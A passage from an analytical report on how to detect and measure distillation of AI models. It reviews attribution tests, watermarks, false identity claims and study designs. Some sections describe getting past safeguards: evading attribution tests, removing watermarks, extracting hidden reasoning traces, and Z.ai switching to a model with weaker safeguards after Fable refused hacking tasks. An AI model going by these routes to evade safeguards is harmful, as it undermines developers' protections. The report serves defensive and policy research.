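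A clearly negative Z means the student is unusually close to that candidate. To measure false alarms, both groups removed the true teacher from the list, so the right answer was to name nobody. They also set the thresholds without using the student type or teacher they were testing.

| Test | Right teacher found | False alarms, new student | False alarms, new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction test, run by Rawat and colleagues | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
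| Prediction test, run by Jang and colleagues on mathematics | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| SCOUT on mathematics | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| SCOUT on conversation | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The prediction test did worse when rival researchers ran it on a similar set of students. In this comparison, rivals have not yet checked SCOUT in the same way. Zero false alarms in 19 trials also does not rule out a substantial false alarm rate, because a test with a true rate of 15 percent would raise none in that many trials about one time in 20.

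SCOUT's most useful result is that it still identified R1 as the source of distilled models that other groups had trained further. It picked R1 from ten candidates for all 12 such models, and did not pick R1 for the two Qwen models from which they all descended. Ten of the 12 had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any more text from R1. But all 12 came from two distilled models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the 12 results are not independent.

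The prediction test needs an earlier version of the student that has not learned from the teacher. When Jang and colleagues used the already distilled parents instead, it identified only three of the 12 models. It also failed for all of R1's students when Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces. This seriously limits the test for Claude and GPT models, whose full traces are normally hidden. SCOUT has difficulty when the candidates include close relatives of the teacher, and further supervised fine-tuning can erase the signs of an earlier teacher. A negative result therefore does not show that a developer never used a particular model. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes another approach, which needs the student's weights but not the teacher's.

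Rawat and colleagues also tried their method on three models with undisclosed training data. Alibaba's QwQ-32B most resembled R1, which DeepSeek released between QwQ's preview and its final version, so the dates fit. R1 itself seemed close to OpenAI's o1 and to the QwQ preview. It also showed a second sign of o1, which uses many unusual characters. But R1's score on this measure was about 13 times the highest score among students that the researchers had trained on o1's answers. They had compared R1 with a much smaller and older DeepSeek model, so differences between the two probably explain much of the result. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the only earlier OpenAI model available was GPT-2 XL, and the result was too uncertain to interpret.

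Rawat and colleagues call these cases a preliminary exploration. One of them works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

### Scoring how heavily a model was distilled

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how heavily models had been distilled. They had an AI judge rate how similar models' answers were to GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5, and took a high score as a sign of heavy distillation. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.74.

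Lee and colleagues checked the measure by fine-tuning a Qwen model on the evaluation data itself. The model's score rose with each pass through the data, but this does not show that the score can detect distillation from other material. Models with a known teacher are a better check. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers scored only 3.77 for similarity to R1 on mathematics problems. On problems from the same collection, Claude scored 4.11 for similarity to GPT-4o, although they considered Claude one of the least distilled models. The score evidently does not track the amount of distillation.

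### When a model calls itself Claude

People often cite screenshots of Chinese models calling themselves Claude or ChatGPT as evidence of distillation. Lee and colleagues studied these false claims systematically, using prompts designed to make models abandon their usual identity. Qwen-Max gave a false identity in 25 percent of attempts, and about a third of those answers referred to Claude. An AI judge identified the false claims, and when the researchers checked its judgements by hand, they agreed in 91 to 100 percent of cases. This check measured how well the judge recognised false identities, not how often distillation caused them.

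The results suggest that false identity claims are only loosely connected to distillation. The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave a false identity in 29 percent of attempts, more often than Qwen-Max. After Meta trained it further, the rate was 8 percent. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate fell from 21 percent to zero. Microsoft's Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, mostly said that Microsoft had developed it, sometimes together with OpenAI. So the measure depends heavily on how carefully a developer teaches its model to give the right name. A distiller can also delete every training example that contains the word "Claude".

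A model can learn the wrong name without deliberate distillation. The open web contains a lot of text by ChatGPT and Claude, including conversations in which they introduce themselves, and this text can end up in pretraining data, as it did with DeepSeek-V3. Prompts that encourage role-play can also lead a model to misidentify itself. Sometimes a service that claims to be Claude is telling the truth, because it may secretly pass requests to Claude, as Anthropic says Moonshot did.

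An impression that a model writes like Claude is no better evidence of where the model came from. Jang and colleagues asked two language models to judge which candidate model had taught each of R1's 12 descendants. The judges identified R1 for 11 or 12 of them from answers to mathematics problems, but for at most one from ordinary conversation.

### Watermarks and altered answers

A company can make its outputs easier to trace by planting a signal in them. In a common kind of text watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before each token, and the model slightly favours green. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens and calculate

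z = (G − T ÷ 2) ÷ √(T ÷ 4)

Ordinary text gives a z near zero. If 600 of 1,000 tokens are green, z is 6.3, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion texts.

A student trained on watermarked text can pick up a weaker version of the preference. If 51 percent of its tokens are green, the company needs about 62,500 tokens to reach a z of 5, and that many are easy to collect. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected such training when only 5 percent of the text was watermarked, with a false alarm probability below one in 100,000, but they needed the student's weights to do so.

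Watermarks work only if the company planted them before the distiller collected the data. Rawat and colleagues cite research showing that later training can often weaken or remove them. Cheung (2026) reports in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that researchers linked to the Chinese military have studied how to remove watermarks while keeping the teacher's capabilities, but the footnote for that claim cites a paper about classifying text on limited hardware.

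Companies can also give suspected distillers altered answers. The three US agencies behind September's advisory recommended subtle changes that make the answers less useful for training, according to ExecutiveGov. Such changes could also serve as a planted signal. Suppose a company gives one group of accounts 20 invented details, each chosen from ten equally plausible options. An unrelated model would match eight or more of them by chance about once in 2,400 tries. That many matches would also link the model to those accounts. But a distiller could find the changes by comparing answers from several models, and a company that suspected the wrong customer would give false information to an honest one.

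### The "watermarks" in Chinese models

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to claim evidence of this kind in July 2026. He said officials were finding "watermarks of our US large language models on many of the Chinese models", according to The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*. MeriTalk dates the remark to a Fox Business interview on 21 July. In the quoted remarks, Bessent did not name a model, a company or a test.

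For a watermark in the technical sense, an American company would have to have planted it and held the key. The day after the interview, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, Axios reported. Bessent may have been using the word loosely for any sign of American origin. Cheung writes that Lee and colleagues' study corroborates Bessent, but the study found that models gave false identities, which are not watermarks. Without a published test result, Bessent's remark adds little to Anthropic's evidence from accounts.

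### How far should one match move belief?

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a follower trained on a certain model's answers. A test gives a match for 80 percent of the models that did so and for 5 percent of those that did not. If the follower's model matches, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 80 percent.

These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate were 15 percent, which is still compatible with SCOUT's zero false alarms in 19 trials, a match would raise the probability to only 57 percent. With the original rates, the probability falls to 5 percent if the model does not match, but that figure is too low if the distiller knows how to defeat the test.

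False self-identification should count for much less. If 40 percent of distilled models call themselves Claude under pressure, and 20 percent of other models do too, one such answer raises the probability of distillation from 20 to 33 percent. A second sign with the same rates, such as a Claude-like style, would raise it to 50 percent if the two signs were independent, but they probably aren't, because training on the same web pages could produce both.

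### Why a match does not measure the gain

Even a perfect test would show only that a transfer took place, not how much the student gained from it. When Rawat and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a teacher's answers, they could identify the teacher after just 32 examples. Yet five of the 24 students they distilled improved too little to keep in the experiment.

The strength of a signature does not indicate how much capability a model gained from its source either. On one set of mathematics problems, seven of R1's 12 descendants had a stronger R1 signature than their parents, although at least five of those seven had received no additional text from R1. Similarly, comparing weights could confirm that Cursor's Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, but could not show how much of its programming ability came from Cursor's own training.

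Two of Rawat and colleagues' student models gained very different amounts from their teachers. One model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 32.6 to 34.0 percent after it learned from Llama 3.3, and the other's rose from 39.8 to 53.4 percent after it learned from GPT-OSS. The method identified the right teacher in both cases.

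## Which study designs could measure each channel's contribution?

Researchers can estimate a channel's counterfactual effect by training a second model without the channel's input, studying events that closed the channel for some developers, or looking for evidence in a company's own records. But a channel's value also depends on which other channels are open, which limits what any of these designs can show.

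### Why the shares may not add up

Suppose a follower can use two channels, distillation and published papers. The table gives the score its model would reach with each combination, in two invented cases.

| Channels available | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Distillation only | 5 | 12 |
| Papers only | 9 | 12 |
| Both | 14 | 14 |

The two channels together add 10 points in either case. When they are complements, each makes the other more useful. For example, the papers might explain how to run reinforcement learning on long tasks, while a rival's answers give the model its first successes on those tasks. Removing distillation lowers the score by 5 points, from 14 to 9, and removing papers lowers it by 9, from 14 to 5. The losses sum to 14 points, or 140 percent of the gain, because 4 of the points require both channels and are therefore counted in both losses.

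When the two channels are substitutes, either one alone gives the follower most of the 10-point gain. Removing one lowers the gain by only 2 points, so the two separate losses sum to 4 points, or 40 percent of the gain. An analyst who studied the channels separately might conclude that neither matters much, even though removing both would eliminate all 10 points.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total when contributors are included one at a time, in every possible order (only two orders for two channels).

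Complements: distillation = (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3, papers = (5 + 9) ÷ 2 = 7

Substitutes: distillation = (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5, papers = (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5

The general formula for channel i among n channels is

φ_i = Σ [k! × (n − k − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S runs through every possible set of the other channels, k is the number of channels in S, and v is the score the follower reaches with those channels. The channels' values always add up to the total gain, which is 10 in both examples.

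A channel's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all possible orders of adding the channels, with each order weighted equally. It does not predict the effect of closing the channel. Distillation has a Shapley value of 3 in the complements case and 5 in the substitutes case, but when it is blocked, the follower loses 5 points in the complements case and only 2 in the substitutes case. A government that used Shapley values to decide where to block distillation would choose the substitutes case, where blocking has less effect.

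The result also depends on what counts as a contributor. The calculation above treats the first 4 points as a baseline from the follower's own chips and researchers. An analyst could instead count those resources as a third contributor and assume that a follower without them would score zero. In the complements case, the Shapley values would then be about 8.3 for the follower's own resources, 3.8 for papers and 1.8 for distillation. Distillation's share would fall from 30 percent of 10 points to 13 percent of 14 points, even though the follower did nothing differently.

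Five channels can be combined in 2^5 = 32 ways, but researchers can observe a follower's score only for the combination it actually used. No realistic study will estimate all 31 other scores. It is more useful to estimate the effect of removing one channel, and of removing two together where one could replace the other.

### Training the same model with and without a channel

The most direct design is an ablation, in which researchers train two versions of a model that differ only in the input they want to study. Moonshot published one for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its October 2026 model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company removed security-related material from two stages of training before it released the weights. A version that kept the material solved 90.5 percent of an internal set of hacking tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81.0 percent, so the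 removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent.

Moonshot did not say that the material came from a rival, so its comparison does not measure distillation. But it shows that a follower can run such a comparison on a model with almost three trillion parameters. Outsiders can now test the released version, but only Moonshot has the other version.

A similar experiment on distillation would start from one pretrained model and vary the examples used for fine-tuning.

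| Version | Source of examples | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Closed rival model | Same reinforcement learning for A, B and C |
| B | Best open-weight model from another developer | Same |
| C | Follower's own earlier model | Same |
| D | None | More reinforcement learning, to use the same total compute |

The difference between A and D would show how much a teacher helps a follower that could otherwise use the compute for its own training. The difference between A and B would show what the closed model adds when open-weight teachers are available, which matters more to anyone trying to block distillation. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI should investigate this question, among others. If A beat B by a wide margin, that would be evidence that distillation from closed models contributes substantially. If A and B were close and both far ahead of C and D, the result would point to released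 weights. A small gap between A and D would point to the follower's own computing and research.

The researchers could convert the result into time by continuing to train version B until it matched version A. If that took 12 more days on the follower's own cluster, access to the closed model would have saved 12 days at that stage. If B never caught up, they would have to estimate how long the follower would take to get better examples from paid experts.

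The Chinese developers have the best data for this experiment, since they know exactly what they collected. American companies could approximate it by using their own models to teach an open-weight student model. OpenAI has run part of it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students that learned coding and defensive security from exact reasoning traces did better than students that learned from summaries, and that the advantage remained after a little reinforcement learning. This shows that hiding the traces protects something of value, but measuring how much a distiller can still gain from the summaries would require a comparison with a student trained on neither.

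Ablations could measure parts of two other channels. For published research, a developer could replace a method it read about with the best one it had before, and measure how much more compute it needs. That would miss the benefit of knowing from the start that the method works. For released weights, Cursor could repeat its coding training starting from an open-weight model older or weaker than Kimi K2.5. To measure the value of having any open-weight model at all, it would have to pretrain its own, which would cost far more. Hiring and theft are much harder to study this way, because nobody can run the same company both with and without a particular engineer.

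To learn whether two channels are complements, researchers would need four runs: one with both inputs, one with each alone and one with neither. In the invented complements case, the calculation is

14 − 5 − 9 + 4 = 4

A positive result means the channels reinforce each other, and a negative result means they replace each other. The substitutes case gives 14 − 12 − 12 + 4 = −6.

Even a well-run ablation can overstate or understate how much a developer benefits from a rival's outputs. It may overstate the loss from removing them, because a developer that expected to lose access would have prepared alternatives months earlier. It may understate the benefit if the pretraining data already included text from the rival's model, or if the developer chose its methods after years of looking at the rival's answers. Small experiments, the kind outsiders can afford, probably overstate the benefit to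 a follower with a very large model, as DeepSeek's comparison on a 32-billion-parameter model may have done.

### Comparing followers before and after a change in access

Researchers can also study events that changed access without anyone planning an experiment. An event study compares a follower's progress before and after such a change. As in Singh and Agrawal's difference-in-differences study of hiring, researchers also need a second group, here developers that the change affected less:

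effect = change in the exposed developers' lag − change in the other developers' lag

The table lists some candidate events.

| Event | What it closed | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024: OpenAI blocks its API in China | Direct access to GPT models | Microsoft continued to offer the models to eligible Chinese customers |
| May 2025: Google and Anthropic replace full reasoning traces with summaries | Traces from Gemini and new Claude models | The US had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China a month earlier |
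| June 2026: Fable 5 goes offline for 19 days | The strongest public Claude model | Older Claude models stayed available |
| October and November 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI tighten their defences | Most extraction of hidden traces | A US rule restricted overseas chip rentals |
| November 2026: Anthropic pauses general releases | Future Claude models | Anthropic also delayed its next pretraining run |

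A simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable because new methods, new American models and changes in chip supply could explain much of any change in the gap between Chinese and American models. OpenAI's block began in July 2024, and six months later DeepSeek's R1 cut the gap to about 3 points, on the figures that SCSP read from Epoch AI's chart. That might suggest that the ban did no harm to Chinese developers, or even helped them by forcing them to rely on themselves. Google and Anthropic hid their full traces in May 2025, and by November the gap had grown to about 9 points, which might suggest that the traces had been very valuable.

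Regional bans are especially weak tests because they stop honest customers more reliably than determined ones. Anthropic extended its own ban in September 2025 to companies under Chinese control anywhere in the world, and later reported distillation on an enormous scale. A study of such a ban measures the effect of the ban, which may be much smaller than the effect of losing access altogether. If a ban removed 20 percent of a follower's access and lengthened its lag by half a month, a simple correction would be

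0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 months for the loss of all access.

The correction assumes that every exchange is equally useful, which is probably wrong. In the *s1* experiment, 1,000 carefully chosen examples produced nearly the same gain as the full 59,000. A follower could therefore lose most of its access with little effect on its capability, then fall much further behind when it loses the last few percent.

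The same problem affects the most promising event, the tightening of defences in late 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a reduction of around 90 to 99 percent in the data distillers harvest. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as measuring this in reasoning tokens, which distillers now extract at a rate 10 to 100 times lower than before. If the same cut applied to Alibaba's average of 1.6 million exchanges a day, 16,000 to 160,000 a day would still get through. Alibaba also still has everything it collected earlier. So continued progress by Chinese developers at the same pace in 2027 would not show that distillation had never helped them.

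A slowdown would be more informative, because two major teacher models became harder to copy at almost the same time. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attacks designed to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Distillers therefore cannot easily replace Claude's traces with those of OpenAI's latest model, although they can still use open-weight models. But the chip rule, which took effect on 19 November, could also cause a slowdown.

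Differences among the Chinese developers might help separate the two causes. Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all extracted reasoning traces. Its account of Xiaomi instead describes replaying customers' sessions through Claude, rewriting conversations and grading answers. If the trace extractors slowed down much more than Xiaomi did, that would be evidence for distillation. If the developers that had rented the most chips abroad slowed down, regardless of how they used Claude, computing power would be the better explanation. But Xiaomi would be the only developer in the comparison group, so an unrelated setback there could distort the result.

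Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, only 11 days after Anthropic announced its results, so Moonshot could have collected most of the model's training data before the new defences took effect. The first models that the defences could have affected heavily will probably come out in 2027.

Scores are also too imprecise to reveal a small effect. Kimi K2.6's 90 percent interval on the ECI was 10.9 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 3.3. Suppose researchers test n models from each group before the change and n after it. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the estimated effect is

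2 × 3.3 ÷ √n

A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level if the effect is about 2.8 times its standard error. At 14 points a year, a six-month delay is 7 points, and detecting it would take about seven models in each of the four sets. A two-month delay is only 2.3 points, and detecting it would take more than 60 models in each set. There are too few leading Chinese developers to supply that many, and a weaker company's models would be a poor substitute. Researchers would do better to give a few models the same hundreds of private tasks, which would reduce the error for each model.

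The Fable 5 suspension is a cleaner event in one respect, because it came without warning and removed the model for everyone. But 19 days is too short to cause a measurable delay, especially when distillers could use the Opus models. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, also reported that the suspension created an opening for Chinese developers trying to expand abroad. New customers bring revenue and usage data, which could speed up a follower's research just as it lost access to a teacher model.

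Anthropic's current pause could last longer. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would not generally release new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If followers depend on access to each new Claude model, their progress should slow as Fable 5.2 becomes outdated. But a slower leader also shortens the lag, whatever happens to distillation, so researchers should measure how fast the followers' scores rise and not just how far behind they are.

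Followers can also still use GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini as teachers during the pause, so it tests what Claude adds to those alternatives, not what closed models contribute as a group. If followers keep improving at their earlier rate, that could mean either that they need no closed teacher or that any closed teacher is enough.

The data on all these events are scattered. The API companies have dated logs showing who collected what and how much the companies blocked. Followers know how much of the collected data they used and which chips they trained on. Cloud companies know who rented overseas chips, and licence applications under the November rule should give the US Commerce Department some of the same information. Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI have the test results. A study that combined these sources would be much stronger than any published comparison, since those rely almost entirely on scores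 and dates.

### Comparing guarded and unguarded skills

American companies let customers use their models for ordinary programming but block many requests for help with hacking, which makes hacking skills harder to distil. If distillation contributes a lot, followers should lag further in hacking than in programming. That difference should be smaller if they rely mainly on published methods and their own computing power.

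Hacking is also simply a different skill, so researchers need a comparison from before the safeguards:

effect = (hacking lag − programming lag, after) − (hacking lag − programming lag, before)

Suppose a follower was six months behind in hacking and five in programming before American companies tightened their safeguards, and nine months behind in hacking and still five in programming afterwards. The effect of the tighter safeguards would be (9 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 3 months.

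The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* makes a similar argument without the earlier comparison. K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leaders reached step 28.5. The Decoder suggests that K3 might have learned general programming and agent skills from Claude but missed the answers that Anthropic blocks. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards off, so the tests revealed skills that a distiller could not easily have accessed through an API.

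On at least some comparisons, there was a larger gap in hacking before Fable 5 and its stronger safeguards. CAISI had earlier tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
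| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 |

Moonshot's model trailed GPT-5 by 15 and 34 points on the two hacking measures but by only 7 in software repair. It trailed Opus 4 by 16 and 7 points in hacking and by 11 in software repair, so the gap was not consistently larger in either skill. A study that used GPT-5 as its baseline could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that used Opus 4. The tiny gap on MMLU-Pro is hard to interpret because all three models scored around 90 percent.

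The Decoder's argument also conflicts with Anthropic's finding that distillation can improve hacking even when the examples contain little about it. If that finding holds, blocking the hacking answers would not fully protect the skill, and the comparison would underestimate distillation's effect. K3's weak hacking scores would also not be clear evidence that it learned from Claude, since learning from Claude should have improved them. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to predict in advance how much improvement should carry over to hacking.

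Task length also complicates the comparison. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks. American companies try to guard against both kinds of task, so safeguards alone do not explain the difference. AISI could not tell whether models got stuck on the networks because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. A better comparison would match hacking tasks with programming tasks of the same length.

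### What the release of Claude Mythos Preview can show

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil that model or its successor, Mythos 5. If followers needed direct access to the strongest hacking model to keep up, they should have fallen further behind in hacking over the following months.

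Moonshot's October model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched June's Mythos 5 in AISI's tests on simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network, so the test could not show which was better at that level. The match is fairly good evidence that Moonshot did not need to distil the restricted models to reach their June level on these tests.

It is weaker evidence against distillation in general, because another strong model to distill from appeared almost immediately. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. That is too few attempts to show which model was better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* later explained that some early comparisons had used an older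 version of Mythos Preview. It found the April version much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but several of the first benchmarks were too easy to show this. So a distiller could have used a strong public model from the spring onward, though perhaps not one as good as Mythos Preview.

Moonshot's own explanation is that it did more reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more compute for the later stages of training. Maier reports that the company found that hacking ability rose steadily as it scaled up those stages, which included some security tasks. This favours Moonshot's own computing power as the explanation, but Moonshot had also collected Claude's reasoning traces between May and July and could have used them in the same stages.

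Moonshot's decision to remove security data complicates any later comparison. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) and *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) both reported the cut at launch. A researcher who didn't know about it might attribute the missing ability to American safeguards and overestimate the importance of distillation.

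Since anyone can download both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI or CAISI could run them on the same hacking and programming tasks. The two models share a pretrained base, so the comparison would isolate the effect of the later training. The evaluators could separate the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning within that training only if Moonshot released intermediate versions or explained what data it added at each step.

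### What Z.ai did when Fable refused

Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking challenges and tried to collect solutions from Fable. Anthropic says they gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. They then used another American company's best model to solve the challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. According to Anthropic, Z.ai employees chose these two models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

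The switch shows that Z.ai wanted help with hacking and had a substitute available. In terms of the invented example, removing one teacher may have lowered Z.ai's score by 2 points, when removing all of them would have lowered it by 10. Someone who measured only the effect of Fable's safeguards would find a small effect and might wrongly conclude that distillation contributed little.

To estimate how much the substitute contributed, Z.ai could retrain GLM-5.3 without the hacking solutions and grades and compare the two versions. If only the hacking scores fell sharply, that would be evidence for distillation. If those scores hardly changed, the public flaw records and Z.ai's own reinforcement learning would be the more likely sources. Outsiders could compare GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2, but Z.ai changed much else between the two. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking,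 slightly longer than most of AISI's range for GLM-5.2. This might suggest that the safeguards had some effect, but the two estimates come from different tests.

### Using records from courts, insiders and audits

The people who decided to use a channel are the most likely to know what it contributed. Developers routinely compare sources of training data before committing to a large training run, so Alibaba probably tested whether Claude's reasoning traces improved Qwen before it collected tens of millions of exchanges. A single internal table of those results would be more informative than most of the public evidence. The table below lists records that could help measure each channel's contribution.

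| Channel | Records needed | Finding that would suggest a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Experiment plans and the papers they cite | The team abandons its own approach for a published one and saves months |
| Released weights | Starting weights of each model and the cost of rejected alternatives | The company had no usable model of its own |
| Distillation | Sources of each training set, with test scores with and without them | Scores fall sharply without the rival's data, even when an open-weight teacher replaces it |
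| Hiring | Joining dates, experiment plans and code changes | Recruits quickly end a long series of failed experiments |
| Theft | Files received and later changes to code or designs | Unusual details from the files appear in the product, and progress speeds up |

Internal company records may be the only practical source of evidence on hiring and theft. Suppose a company spends four months on a training problem, hires an engineer from a rival and solves it in two weeks. The engineer may have made little difference if the company's plans show that the team had already scheduled the successful experiment, but the case for a large effect is much stronger if the engineer proposed it on the first day. Researchers would need many such cases, and they would need to include hires that didn't work out because companies tend to remember the successes.

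The teacher's logs can provide part of the evidence on distillation. Anthropic says it followed MiniMax's distillation campaign from data collection to the launch of the resulting model. Regular tests of MiniMax's public models during the same months could have shown whether the skills MiniMax targeted, agentic coding and tool use, improved more than others. For Z.ai, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in ten days that went through a system for cleaning reasoning traces. That shows how Z.ai prepared the data but not how much its models improved.

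A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. US trade secret law allows damages for a defendant's unjust enrichment, which courts have sometimes measured by the development costs the defendant avoided. To calculate this, experts for both sides must estimate what the defendant would have spent without the secrets, which is close to the counterfactual effect of having them. But each expert works for one side, many disputes settle before experts produce these estimates, and American courts have limited power to obtain records from companies in China.

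Insiders can fill some gaps more quickly. An anonymous source has blamed better American defences for part of GLM-5.5's delay. A researcher could make such an account more useful by asking how long each cause delayed the model, what the team tried instead, and whether internal schedules support the answer. Several people at the same company might repeat one manager's explanation, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than a dated schedule.

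An independent audit could cover more. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company may let outsiders examine sensitive research data and publish their conclusions without the underlying evidence. A follower could let an auditor inspect its training sets, rerun a few comparisons and publish only the estimated months saved. Moonshot could use such an audit to answer the accusation about Fable 5. The auditor would need to know whether and when any Fable outputs entered K3's training, and how K3 scored immediately before and after.

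Companies have reasons to resist these audits. A Chinese developer would have to admit to using Claude to prove that it had gained little from it, and one that had gained a lot would be giving evidence to a government that might sanction it. American companies might be equally reluctant to help an auditor show that blocking distillation would delay their rivals by only a few weeks. Voluntary audits would therefore be a biased sample. The bias would be smaller if companies had to agree to the audit and the publication of its results before anyone ran the comparisons.
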